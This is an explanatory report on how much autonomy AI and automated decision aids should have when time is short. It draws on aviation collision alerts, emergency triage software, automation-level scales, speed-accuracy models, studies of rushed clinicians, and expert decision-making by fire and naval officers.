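# How Much Autonomy AI Decision Aids Should Have When Time Is Short

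## Decision aids, autonomy and two kinds of time pressure

A decision aid is a system that recommends a decision to a person or, if permitted, carries it out. Airlines, hospitals, armed forces and software companies use such systems, and a growing number run on artificial intelligence. Usually a person checks what the aid proposes before anything happens. Checking takes time, and designers and regulators disagree about what to do when time is short. Some would let the aid do more by itself, some would let it do less, and some would divide the work differently.

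An airline pilot may hear a collision-avoidance system announce "Climb, climb" over the cockpit speaker. The system is an older kind of decision aid that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance to flight crews, says the most common version issues this instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The pilot has 5 seconds to start the manoeuvre, or 2.5 seconds if the system then strengthens or reverses its advice. Pilots may decline if the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or if they are certain they can see the other aircraft. But the aircraft they see may not be the one that set off the alarm, and the FAA concedes that checking whether the threat is valid "may not be possible in real time".

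*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. A nurse at the front desk enters the patient's vital signs and complaint, and within seconds the screen shows a recommended urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with a short explanation. The nurse can assign a different level. The recommendation affects the doctor only indirectly, through the order in which patients arrive. The screen sets no time limit, so the nurse can spend two extra minutes on a doubtful case, but when the waiting room is full, the people behind that patient wait longer.

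Neither aid takes action itself. A decision aid's *autonomy* is how far it may go without a person's approval, from only showing information to acting alone. Autonomy is a permission rather than a measure of skill, so a hospital could let the same triage software assign levels by itself without changing its code. *Verification* is what a person does to find out whether the aid's output is right before it takes effect. A nurse who retakes the patient's pulse because the recommended level looks odd is verifying the recommendation, while one who clicks "accept" is only approving it, which is much quicker.

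### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. In this model, the main test of a setting is how it affects the performance of the people involved, since automation changes their work and can add new coordination work. Two further tests are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

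The triage system's autonomy varies so much between stages that a single overall rating would not be useful. Staff still gather much of the information by measuring the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and temperature and asking what is wrong. The analysis is almost entirely automatic, with a statistical model using those entries to estimate the probabilities that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed. At the choice stage, the system makes a recommendation and the nurse decides. It has no part in the action stage, when people move the patient to a bed, a fast-track area or a chair.

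Finer scales divide up the levels as well. van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, put names to an eight-level scale that NASA researchers had devised. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 8 the person sets a mission goal and can neither follow progress nor intervene. Most of the interest lies in between:

- At level 4 the machine proposes ranked tasks and the person picks one, but if the person has not picked within a preset time, the machine goes ahead with its own proposal.
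- At level 5 the machine selects from a set of prepared plans, and the person has a limited time to veto the selection before it starts.
- At level 6 the machine acts and informs the person, who can override it only once the action has begun.

Van Tuijn and colleagues class level 4 as keeping the human "in the loop", but that holds only if the human is quick enough. If an operator has ten seconds to judge a proposal that takes thirty seconds to assess, the machine will often act on its own ranking. Time pressure can therefore raise an aid's autonomy in practice even when nobody has changed its nominal level.

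Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with their fellow researcher Kaber, agreed that existing models of types and levels of automation may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. Such scales are safer to use for specifying who may do what than for predicting how well that arrangement will work.

### Deadline pressure, surge and self-imposed tempo

The pilot is under *deadline pressure*: too little time for the single decision at hand. The emergency department is in a *surge*, a period in which cases arrive faster than the people who handle them normally can. The US military's rules on autonomous weapons contain the same pair. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes special provision for defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks", that is, against one missile that arrives very soon or a great many that arrive together. (These rules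 may be about to change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.)

The difference matters because it determines which cases a slow check harms. Under deadline pressure, the time to act runs out, so a pilot who is still scanning the sky has in effect chosen not to manoeuvre, and extra pilots would hardly help. In a surge, the person can nearly always take longer over the present case, but this delays the cases still in the queue, and extra staff help a good deal. Both kinds of pressure can also occur together, as when a patient with a failing heart walks into a crowded waiting room.

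Both kinds of time pressure can be expressed as *time required* divided by *time available*. Time required is how long a person needs to do the task to a given standard, and time available is how long the situation allows. If the ratio is above 1, the person cannot finish the task to that standard. *Combining Time and Intensity Effects in Assessing Operator Information-Processing Load* (Hendy, Liao and Milgram, 1997) presents a model in which this ratio determines both how loaded people feel and how well they perform, and tests it against data from simulated air traffic control. *Operator work load*, an evaluation of a large interactive computer system, also found the ratio to be a significant and easily used measure of mental load.

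Experimenters can set the ratio directly. In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) trained twenty people to read the state of a system from a display, then limited them to 100%, 50% or 25% of their own unhurried time, giving ratios of 1, 2 and 4. Because the limits were set individually, slow and fast readers faced the same pressure, which they would not under a flat limit of, say, two seconds.

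In a surge, the time available per patient is an average, and it falls as more patients arrive even if no individual patient is harder or more urgent. Suppose a triage nurse needs four minutes per patient. With 12 arrivals an hour, she has five minutes for each, so the ratio of time needed to time available is 0.8. With 20 arrivals, she has three minutes for each, and the ratio is 1.33.

The ratio also depends on the task. A pilot needs a couple of seconds to obey "Climb, climb", so with a 5-second limit the ratio for obeying is well below 1. If finding and identifying the other aircraft takes 15 seconds, the ratio for verifying the advice is 3. Much of the dispute about autonomy concerns situations like this, where a person has time to follow or refuse the advice but not to check whether it is right.

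An organisation can also create time pressure itself, independently of physics or the public, by setting a pace that its own checkers cannot match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that ordered its software developers to double their output with AI. The developers produced more code changes, but human review capacity did not grow, and work piled up. The company kept pace by letting changes bypass human review through AI review and automatic approval, rather than by getting people to review faster. The rough measures of quality held up. Changes that developers later had to undo rose 1.4-fold per developer while all changes rose 1.8-fold, though this counts only the faults that somebody noticed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that the extra load can tire reviewers and lead them to check code superficially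 or skip checks. It also cites the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review of code.

Unlike a surge, this tempo is one the organisation can call off, though in practice the two are hard to tell apart. After the three emergency departments adopted the triage system, the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the system. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without adding staff. The comparison is before-and-after, and Levin works for the diagnostics company Danaher. At least some of the saved time went into seeing more patients, which is presumably what a crowded hospital wants, but it means that an aid that speeds up the work does not necessarily leave staff more time to check the aid.

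### Relying too much and too little

A person using a decision aid can err through *overreliance*, which is accepting the aid's advice when it is wrong, or *underreliance*, which is rejecting it when it is right.

An example with numbers helps, and hospital admissions supply a realistic starting point. Nover and colleagues (2025), in a study that the medical reference service epocrates summarises, compared a machine-learning model with triage nurses at predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit. The model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%. So take 1,000 patients. The aid is right about 854 and wrong about 146. Suppose now, and from here on the figures are invented, that a nurse sees each prediction and responds as follows:

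| | Nurse accepts the advice | Nurse rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right (854) | 800 | 54 (underreliance) |
| Aid is wrong (146) | 100 (overreliance) | 46 |

The nurse's rate of overreliance is 100 out of 146, or 68%, and her rate of underreliance is 54 out of 854, or about 6%. She corrected 46 of the aid's wrong predictions but rejected 54 correct ones, so the nurse and aid together got 846 patients right, eight fewer than the aid would have alone. When an aid is usually right, even a small tendency to reject good advice can cancel the benefit of catching bad advice. (Nover and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they found that adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement over the model alone.) The count also treats every error as equally bad, though a hospital would consider some errors worse than others.

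*Automation bias* is narrower than overreliance. It is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own looking and thinking, and it leads people both to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the aid failed to flag. The table is enough to count overreliance, but identifying automation bias also requires knowing what the person would have done without the aid. If the nurse would have misjudged 60 of the 146 patients on her own, then the aid caused 40 of her 100 wrong acceptances, because she would have judged those patients correctly without it. The aid still reduces her total errors across the 1,000 patients, from the 184 she would have made alone at 81.6% accuracy to 154.

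"Bias" may be an unfair word for some of those 40. A nurse who has no time to check for herself, and who defers to a predictor that is on average better than she is, may be making a sensible choice. She will still be counted as overreliant whenever the predictor is wrong.

### Three answers

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about how much autonomy an aid should have once the time required exceeds the time available.

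One answer is to give the aid more autonomy when time is short. If a person cannot finish checking before the decision is due, their approval adds delay but no information, and a reliable aid would do better to act at once. The Department of Defense partly takes this approach. It normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It waives that review for certain systems that defend against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only objects, such as incoming missiles.

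The opposite answer is to give the aid less autonomy. A hurried person catches fewer of the aid's mistakes, so this is the worst time to remove the remaining safeguards. If there is a safe default, meaning an action or inaction that does the least harm while the decision is pending, the aid can fall back on it until someone has had time to look. The same weapons directive similarly requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended to break off or get further input from an operator.

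The remaining answer is to change how people and machines divide the work. Human attention is scarce, and it is far more valuable in some cases, and at some stages of a decision, than in others. For a fleet of uncrewed naval boats, van Tuijn and colleagues sketched a design in which the machine gathers and interprets information largely by itself, carries out routine manoeuvres unprompted, and needs a person's approval for anything dangerous or escalatory. They developed it after two naval experts worked through a scenario of rising urgency and found no single level of automation best throughout. Two other experts then assessed the mixed design. Four experts' opinions are limited evidence, and van Tuijn and colleagues note that operators may lose track of which actions are waiting for them and which the machine has already taken.

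## How accuracy falls when people decide faster

The choice between these three answers depends partly on how much worse people judge when they hurry. This is easiest to measure when one person makes a choice without a machine. The *speed-accuracy tradeoff* is the rise in errors when a person answers sooner on the same task. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first evidence of it in choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people to pick the longer of two lines that differed slightly in length. Henmon sorted the answers by response time and found that accuracy changed with time in an orderly way. Researchers have since found the tradeoff in ants, bumblebees and monkeys.

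### Evidence, noise and a boundary

A person choosing between two answers usually has evidence that is only partly reliable. *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* describes rats in the same position. Lights flash to the rat's left and right, about three-quarters of them on the side that holds a reward, and the rat can choose a side at any time. A single flash is weak evidence, and most of the 32 rats were right more often when they waited longer.

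The *drift-diffusion model* treats such a choice as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero and moves towards the correct answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise of strength s pushes it back and forth. The person answers correctly if the tally reaches a boundary at +a, and wrongly if it reaches −a. The drift is high when the evidence is clear or the person reads it well. The boundary is the amount of evidence the person requires before answering, so a more cautious person has a higher boundary. People can change the boundary much more easily than they can change the drift.

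Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), give the error rate and the average time to decide:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

Errors become rarer as the boundary moves out, because noise must push the tally further against the drift to cause one. In the formula for time, a/v is how long the tally would take to reach a boundary without noise. The factor tanh(va/s²) lies between 0 and 1 and shortens that time, because noise sometimes pushes the tally to a boundary early.

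For a fairly hard choice with v = 0.5 and s = 1, a boundary of 2 gives an error rate of 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, and a mean decision time of 4 × tanh(1), or about 3.05 seconds. If the person lowers the boundary to 1, the mean time falls by about 70%, to 2 × tanh(0.5), or about 0.92 seconds, but the error rate more than doubles, to 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

| Boundary a | Mean decision time (seconds) | Error rate |
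|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.43 | 5% |
| 2 | 3.05 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 38% |

In the table, each second saved reduces accuracy more as the boundary gets lower. Lowering the boundary from 3 to 2 reduces accuracy by about 3 percentage points for each second saved, lowering it from 2 to 1 by about 7, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 by about 16. Speeding up therefore reduces accuracy much less for a careful person than for someone who is already rushing.

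Bogacz and colleagues also show that, with evidence of this kind, no other procedure reaches the same accuracy in less time on average, so people can at best match the table. However, the model is best suited to two-way choices that take about a second, while a doctor making a diagnosis has many possible answers and several minutes. The general shape of the tradeoff may carry over to such work, but the numbers will not.

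### When the hasty answer is the better one

A higher error rate can be worth accepting if other decisions are waiting. Bogacz and colleagues measure success by *reward rate*, the number of correct answers per unit of time, including both the decision and the gap before the next one. With the same v and s, a gap of 2 seconds and the boundary at 2, a person makes about 11.9 decisions a minute and gets 10.5 right. Lowering the boundary to 1 raises this to 20.5 decisions, with 15.0 right. If the gap is 20 seconds, the boundary at 2 gives more correct answers, 2.3 a minute compared with 2.1, because deciding faster saves only a small part of each cycle.

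In a surge the next case has already arrived, so the gap is short and the best boundary is low. But reward rate includes no penalty for a wrong answer beyond the loss of a right one. In the 2-second example, the hasty person also makes 5.5 errors a minute, compared with 1.4 for the careful person. If each error does 1.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the careful person does more good overall, and an emergency department presumably gives a missed heart attack far more weight than that.

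The best boundary also depends on how difficult the case is. It is low for very easy cases, because they need little evidence, and for cases with no usable evidence (v = 0), because the person learns nothing by waiting and does best to guess at once. A reviewer who cannot see the facts behind a recommendation is close to the second situation, so extra minutes will not help much.

Evidence is mixed on how well people set the boundary. Heitz cites experiments in which they came close to the setting that maximises reward rate, even when the best setting changed from one block of trials to the next. Bogacz and colleagues cite others in which people favoured accuracy even though the experimenters had told them to maximise reward.

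### A lowered boundary and a hard deadline

Unlike a lowered boundary, a hard deadline stops the tally wherever it is, and the person has to give whichever answer is ahead. For a cut-off at time T, Bogacz and colleagues give the error rate as Φ(−(v/s)√T), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the worked example, cutting off every decision at 0.92 seconds produces errors in about 32% of cases. Lowering the boundary to 1 produced only 27% errors with the same average decision time. A fixed cut-off would have to come at about 1.5 seconds to match that error rate.

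The difference arises because a person with a boundary stops early when the evidence is clear, which leaves more time for unclear cases, while a fixed cut-off gives every case the same time. A triage nurse with a full waiting room can still decide the obvious cases quickly and use the extra seconds on doubtful ones, but a pilot with 5 seconds to respond to "Climb, climb" cannot use time from the next alarm.

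Heitz sorts experimenters' methods by which kind of hurry they produce. Many experimenters tell people to be fast or to be accurate, although each person interprets that differently. The psychologist Fitts instead gave people a point for each answer that was both fast and correct. When he wanted speed, he took away half a point for a slow correct answer and only a tenth for a fast wrong one. When he wanted accuracy, he swapped the two penalties. Other experimenters announce a deadline or shorten the pause before the next trial. All these methods lead people to change how much evidence they demand.

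With a *response signal*, by contrast, people must answer at a moment they cannot predict, so they cannot plan and must use whatever information they have gathered. Dambacher and Hübner tested announced deadlines and response signals on the same people doing the same task and found similar results, though performance was somewhat poorer with the signals. Heitz suggests that watching for the signal probably takes extra effort, and that a predictable deadline lets people prepare.

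### Guessing, skimming and changing the method

Besides lowering the boundary, people can answer sooner by simply guessing. Ollman proposed that hurried people mix instant guesses with slow, fully considered answers, and results from a simple colour task seemed to support this. Swensson then gave people a harder task, judging which of two tilted rectangles was longer, and excluded the answers that were probably guesses. Accuracy in the remaining answers still varied with the time taken. This suggests that hurried people sometimes guess, but also make real judgments based on less evidence.

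*The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) describes several other responses. *Acceleration* means doing the same thinking faster, and *filtering* means using only the most important information. People tend to do one or the other, but some do neither and miss the deadline. In one experiment, participants missed more deadlines as the time limits tightened, and a small group accounted for all of the missed deadlines.

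During acceleration, a person takes in more evidence per second, which amounts to a higher drift, and accuracy need not fall while this lasts. Filtering reduces accuracy only a little if the person knows which information matters. Early experiments suggested that people under time pressure concentrate on negative information, but later ones found that some concentrate on positive information. Maule and Summers explain the difference by pointing out that different information was important in different tasks.

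People differ in how much accuracy they lose when they decide faster. Heitz and Engle had people report the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working-memory capacity (roughly, how much someone can hold in mind while working) were equally poor at the shortest deadlines and about equally good when they had enough time. In between, accuracy rose faster in the high-capacity group. An untimed test would not have shown this difference, which is a reason for caution about using untimed tests to certify people for hurried work.

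A more radical response is to change the method of deciding. Suppose a manager must choose among five suppliers, knows where to find six facts about each, and needs 2 seconds to read a fact. Reading all 30 takes a minute. With only 20 seconds, the manager can read 10. Going supplier by supplier, the manager would read everything about one, most of the facts about another, and nothing about the other three. Comparing all five on the two most important facts also takes 20 seconds and is probably better.

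Researchers call the thorough method *compensatory*, because a strength on one point can make up for a weakness on another. The quick method is *non-compensatory*, so a supplier that fails on price is rejected however good its service. Maule and Summers credit Payne, Bettman and Johnson with finding that non-compensatory methods can lead to better outcomes than compensatory ones when time is short. How much people lose by hurrying therefore depends on whether they switch to the quick method or try to do the thorough one faster.

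Most of this research studies students choosing between imaginary apartments or gambles. Maule and Summers surveyed 220 experienced managers about a recent decision they had made under time pressure, and identified six strategies for coping with it. Some managers felt the pressure had made the decision worse, and others felt it had helped. Because the survey relies on the managers' recollections, it is better evidence of what they think they do than of whether the strategies work.

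### Radiologists and doctors against the clock

Experiments on skilled work are fewer and smaller. Five radiologists at a teaching hospital each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27%). Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

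This loss is larger than the drift-diffusion model predicts. In the model, if a person with a 10% error rate halves their mean decision time by lowering the boundary, their error rate rises to about 19%, which is 11 or 12 scans out of 60. With so few scans, the difference may be due to chance. Dictating the report also takes time, so if the radiologists could not dictate much faster, they had less than half as long to look at each scan.

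Time pressure may also change the kind of errors people make. Fourteen other radiologists read ninety images in three batches, each at a different speed, and raised fewer false alarms when they had less time. Nearly all coped with half their original time, but said they could not have kept up that pace.

The results are less consistent for doctors making diagnoses. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 42 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Saudi hospitals into two groups and gave them eight written cases. The 23 residents under time pressure took 96 seconds per case on average, against 152 seconds for the others. Their accuracy score was 0.33, against 0.51 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1 with half marks for partly correct diagnoses.

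*The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents* (ALQahtani, 2021) describes an experiment in which the time pressure was invented. After each case, residents saw one bar for the work left and another for the time left, with messages that they were falling behind. The bars did not reflect how fast they were working, and there was no time limit.

*The etiology of diagnostic errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) reports almost no loss of accuracy when doctors decided faster. In that study, 204 Canadian residents were given 20 computer-based cases. The group tested in 2010 was told to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the group tested in 2011 was told to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group averaged 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% of the diagnoses right, while the careful group averaged 89 seconds and got 45.0% right.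 Because the groups came from different years, the quick group may have been more skilled, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy. But *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino, Ilgen and colleagues, 2015) reports a later study that randomly assigned 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions and again found no significant difference in accuracy. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* reports a further experiment in which time pressure made emergency physicians faster but did not significantly affect whether they named the expected condition, a blood clot in the lung. That experiment was small, though, and could easily have missed a real effect.

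The largest reported loss of accuracy is in *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 residents in Messina and eight AI language models on 60 multiple-choice cases in obstetrics and gynaecology, 20 of them with a time limit. The residents' accuracy fell from 73.2% without a limit to 49.6% with one. The models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

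The experiment cannot show that the models withstood time pressure better than the residents. A language model does not feel time pressure, and it is unclear what a time limit would change unless someone restricts how much computing the model does. The models' scores more likely dropped because the 20 timed questions were harder. Martinelli and colleagues adjust the residents' timed score for difficulty, raising it to 56.5% by multiplying it by 1.139, which is also the ratio of the models' two scores. If the models' drop measures the difficulty of the questions, it cannot also measure how the models respond to pressure.

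After adjustment, the residents' accuracy still falls by about 17 percentage points, close to what Alqahtani and colleagues found. This figure is uncertain because the study is inconsistent about the questions used. In the methods section, the timed and untimed questions are separate sets, but in the discussion, residents answer identical questions under both conditions, in which case adjusting for difficulty would make no sense. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

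### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the participants actually hurried:

| | Change in time per case | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, CT scans | 50% less | major misses rose from 10% to 27% |
| Saudi residents, written cases | 37% less | accuracy score fell from 0.51 to 0.33 |
| Canadian residents, written cases | 22% less | correct diagnoses fell from 45.0% to 44.5% |

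Accuracy should fall only slightly when people save a little time and much more when they save a lot. These results fit that pattern, but three experiments on different tasks are too few to establish how the loss grows with the time saved. The wording of the Canadian instruction also matters, because people told to be as quick as possible without making mistakes will give up only the time they think they can spare. The Saudi residents had a similar instruction but then learned after every case that they were late.

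In a later experiment, *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, ALQahtani, Rotgans, Mamede and colleagues (2018) found that residents under pressure again did worse, reported more stress and came up with fewer possible diagnoses. Considering fewer diagnoses is a form of filtering, and it is harmful if it leaves out the right one.

Extra time also helps only people who know enough to use it. In a fuller version of the drift-diffusion model, the drift varies from case to case and sometimes points towards the wrong answer. If the drift averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it points the wrong way in 16% of cases, and Bogacz and colleagues show that the error rate can never fall below that share, however long the person thinks. A resident who does not know the signs of Addison's disease will not recognise them by rereading the case. This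 may be why the careful Canadian residents, who still got more than half their cases wrong, gained so little from their extra 20 seconds. Alqahtani and colleagues found that time pressure reduced accuracy only when the cases were not too difficult and the doctors had an intermediate level of expertise, but they looked for this pattern after seeing the data, and their sample was small.

Extra time makes a large difference when people can use it to gather new information. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answered clinical questions first from memory, with no time limit, and then with a medical search system under low, medium or high time pressure. From memory, each group got roughly a third of the answers right. With the search system, 65% of answers were correct under low pressure, 55% under medium pressure and 41% under high pressure. Experiments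 that use written cases probably understate how much haste reduces the accuracy of a doctor who still has to examine the patient and order tests, because a written case puts all its information on one page.

Some researchers doubt that fast thinking causes errors at all, because doctors tend to spend longer on the cases they get wrong. In the Canadian experiment, residents took 17 seconds longer on average on cases they got wrong than on cases they got right. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, compared each of 117 residents' correct diagnoses with the same resident's incorrect ones, so the result could not come from abler doctors also being faster. Residents still took less time on correct diagnoses (115 seconds) than on incorrect ones (129 seconds).

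These results are compatible with a speed-accuracy tradeoff. A weak drift makes decisions both slower and more error-prone, so in a mixture of easy and hard cases, wrong answers tend to be slower than right ones even if the person's caution never changes. *Fast and slow errors* notes that in the simplest version of the model, where all cases are equally hard, fast and slow answers given at the same level of caution are equally accurate, but lowering the boundary still reduces accuracy. The time a doctor spent on a case is therefore weak evidence of how accurate she would have been if rushed. To measure that, experimenters have to rush people on comparable cases.

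Comparing fast workers with slow ones has a similar flaw, since it mixes up the effects of skill and caution, as *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains. *Computed tomographic colonography* reports that among radiologists reading CT scans of the colon in ordinary practice, a 16% longer reading time was associated with only a 1% higher detection rate. These radiologists took half an hour over an average normal scan, so they may already have had nearly all the time they could use. Or the faster ones may have been better and needed less. Monteiro and colleagues found such a difference in skill, with experienced emergency physicians answering faster and more accurately than residents.

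## How experienced people decide under pressure in the field

The drift-diffusion model can explain the experienced physicians' advantage over residents as a higher drift, but it does not explain how experience raises the drift. Researchers in *naturalistic decision making* look for the answer by studying experienced people doing their own jobs, often with little time, unclear goals and high stakes.

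### Fire officers who saw no choice to make

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end without interruption. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline with the officer and went through the *decision points*, the moments when a commander could have acted differently. They asked what the officer had noticed, what other options there had been, and why the officer had acted that way.

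The 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, contained 156 decision points. The researchers had expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options, but most did not even do that:

| How the commander settled the decision | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 127 | 81% |
| Compared two or more options | 18 | 12% |
| Devised an option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

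The officers rarely felt that they had made a decision. Most could not name an alternative when asked, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one, such as a mistake a novice might make. More than 80% of the decisions took less than a minute, not counting the time officers spent working out what was happening, which Klein and colleagues came to see as often the most important part.

Commanders matched a fire to one particular earlier fire at only three of the 127 decision points. In one case, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered an earlier fire where a billboard had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Usually, hundreds of past fires had merged in commanders' memories into a few types, each with its usual layout, dangers and remedies.

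When commanders did compare options, they based their choice on one or two considerations. For example, one officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned. The officer could use what remained of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and chose the ladder because it was safer.

At an oil pumping station fire that burned for a week, crews compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. The fire was unlike anything the local crews had seen, so lack of experience is the obvious explanation. But they also had more time and decided in groups, and either could have led them to compare options more often.

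### From a cue to an action

Klein and colleagues used these interviews to develop the idea of the *recognition-primed decision*, in which an expert takes the first workable action that a familiar situation brings to mind. One of their cases, a fire in an apartment building, shows most of the steps in such a decision.

The commander saw no smoke at the front of the building, but in the basement he found flames climbing the laundry chute. These *cues* matched a type of fire he knew, one that the building channels upwards. Recognising the type gave him an *expectation* (he could still contain the fire), a *goal* (put it out) and a *typical action* (attack it from above), so he sent a hose to the second floor.

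Then he found that the fire had already passed the third floor, and he saw smoke coming from the eaves. He hadn't expected this, and he concluded that the fire must have reached the top of the chute and spread along the ceiling towards the front. His goal changed from putting out the fire to getting people out, so he called for more crews to search the building. He never weighed evacuating the building against hosing the fire, because each time he assessed the fire, he recognized what to do.

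If the match is doubtful and there is time, the expert also *mentally simulates* the action, imagining it and looking for what could go wrong. Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman lying face down across the metal supports of a highway sign. The standard harness fastens at the front, so he imagined turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected the idea. A rescue strap had the same problem, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind, and called for one. He had considered four ideas, one at a time, in less than a minute.

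An expert who spots a flaw in a plan may also be able to adjust it instead of dropping it. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, considers this an advantage over comparing options, because a comparison only picks the best existing plan and doesn't improve it.

The rescue also exposed a weakness in the method. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slipped through hers and fell. Another crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander later realised that he could have secured her with a rope around her wrists, but crews had stopped thinking of ropes as rescue equipment, and the idea had not occurred to him. Experts can use mental simulation to reject a bad idea only if they imagine how it would fail, and they cannot use it to test a good idea that never came to mind.

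### How far to trust the interviews

These findings rest on what people remembered about their own thinking, and 13 of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year before the interview. An officer might have briefly compared two options and later forgotten the one he rejected, or never been aware of comparing them. Klein and colleagues reply that their questions were biased toward finding deliberate comparison. They looked for it first, accepted another description only when they could not find it, and chose difficult incidents, where it should have been most common. Even so, they present the model as a hypothesis suggested by the interviews.

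The percentages also depend on how the researchers counted. They decided what qualified as a decision point, partly by inference, and did not formally measure whether two people would classify the same point the same way. Leaving out the more obvious steps would probably have reduced the share settled by recognition. Klein puts that share at between 50% and 95% in later studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers, military planners and other firefighters.

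More seriously, the fireground study did not measure whether the decisions were good. Its subjects were senior officers, only five of the incidents had a disappointing outcome, and it had no comparison group of novices. It therefore shows how successful commanders say they decide, but not whether deciding this way made them successful.

Klein cites a chess experiment that addresses part of this gap. Sixteen skilled players thought aloud about four difficult positions, and the researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) worth playing. Of the players' 64 first ideas, 41 (64%) were among those 20 moves. First ideas were far better than chance, but more than a third were poor. The experiment does not show how many of the poor ones the players would have corrected with more thought. Chess also has fixed rules, and players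 can see the whole board.

In a 2015 study, Cohen-Hatton and colleagues relied less on memory by fitting British fire commanders with helmet cameras and using the footage to prompt them about their decisions. The commanders usually went straight from assessing the situation to acting, which supports the idea that experts recognise what to do. But they showed little sign of thinking through the consequences first, so mental simulation may be rarer in practice than the interviews suggest.

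### The Navy study and the Vincennes

Warships pose a harder problem, because the crew often cannot see what they are dealing with. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993), Kaempf, Miller and Wolf interviewed 31 experienced members of the air-defence teams on US Navy cruisers about 14 real incidents. They identified 183 decisions, 103 of them about what the situation was. When the officers chose what to do, they recognised a suitable action 95% of the time and compared several options 5% of the time.

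In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that the officers assessed situations in 87% of cases by matching features of an aircraft's behaviour to something they had met before. In 12%, they built a story to explain conflicting evidence. For example, an officer might suppose that a silent aircraft has a broken radio.

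If experts assess most situations by matching, the main danger is a wrong match, because the action follows so quickly. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its radar picked up an aircraft that had just taken off from Iran. The captain took it for an attacking warplane and shot it down. It was an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died. The Navy's investigators found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending.

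Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, compare this case with the opposite mistake. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate USS Stark had judged that an approaching aircraft was no threat and held his fire, and its missiles killed dozens of his crew. Both captains needed a better reading of the aircraft. Making captains generally quicker to shoot might have saved the Stark, but it would have made another Vincennes more likely.

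The cues often do not show clearly whether an aircraft is a threat. Crews usually treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. A low-flying aircraft that slows down may be aiming a weapon, or it may be slowing for an innocent reason. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that a commander with full information would use about twelve such cues, and that two or three are not enough.

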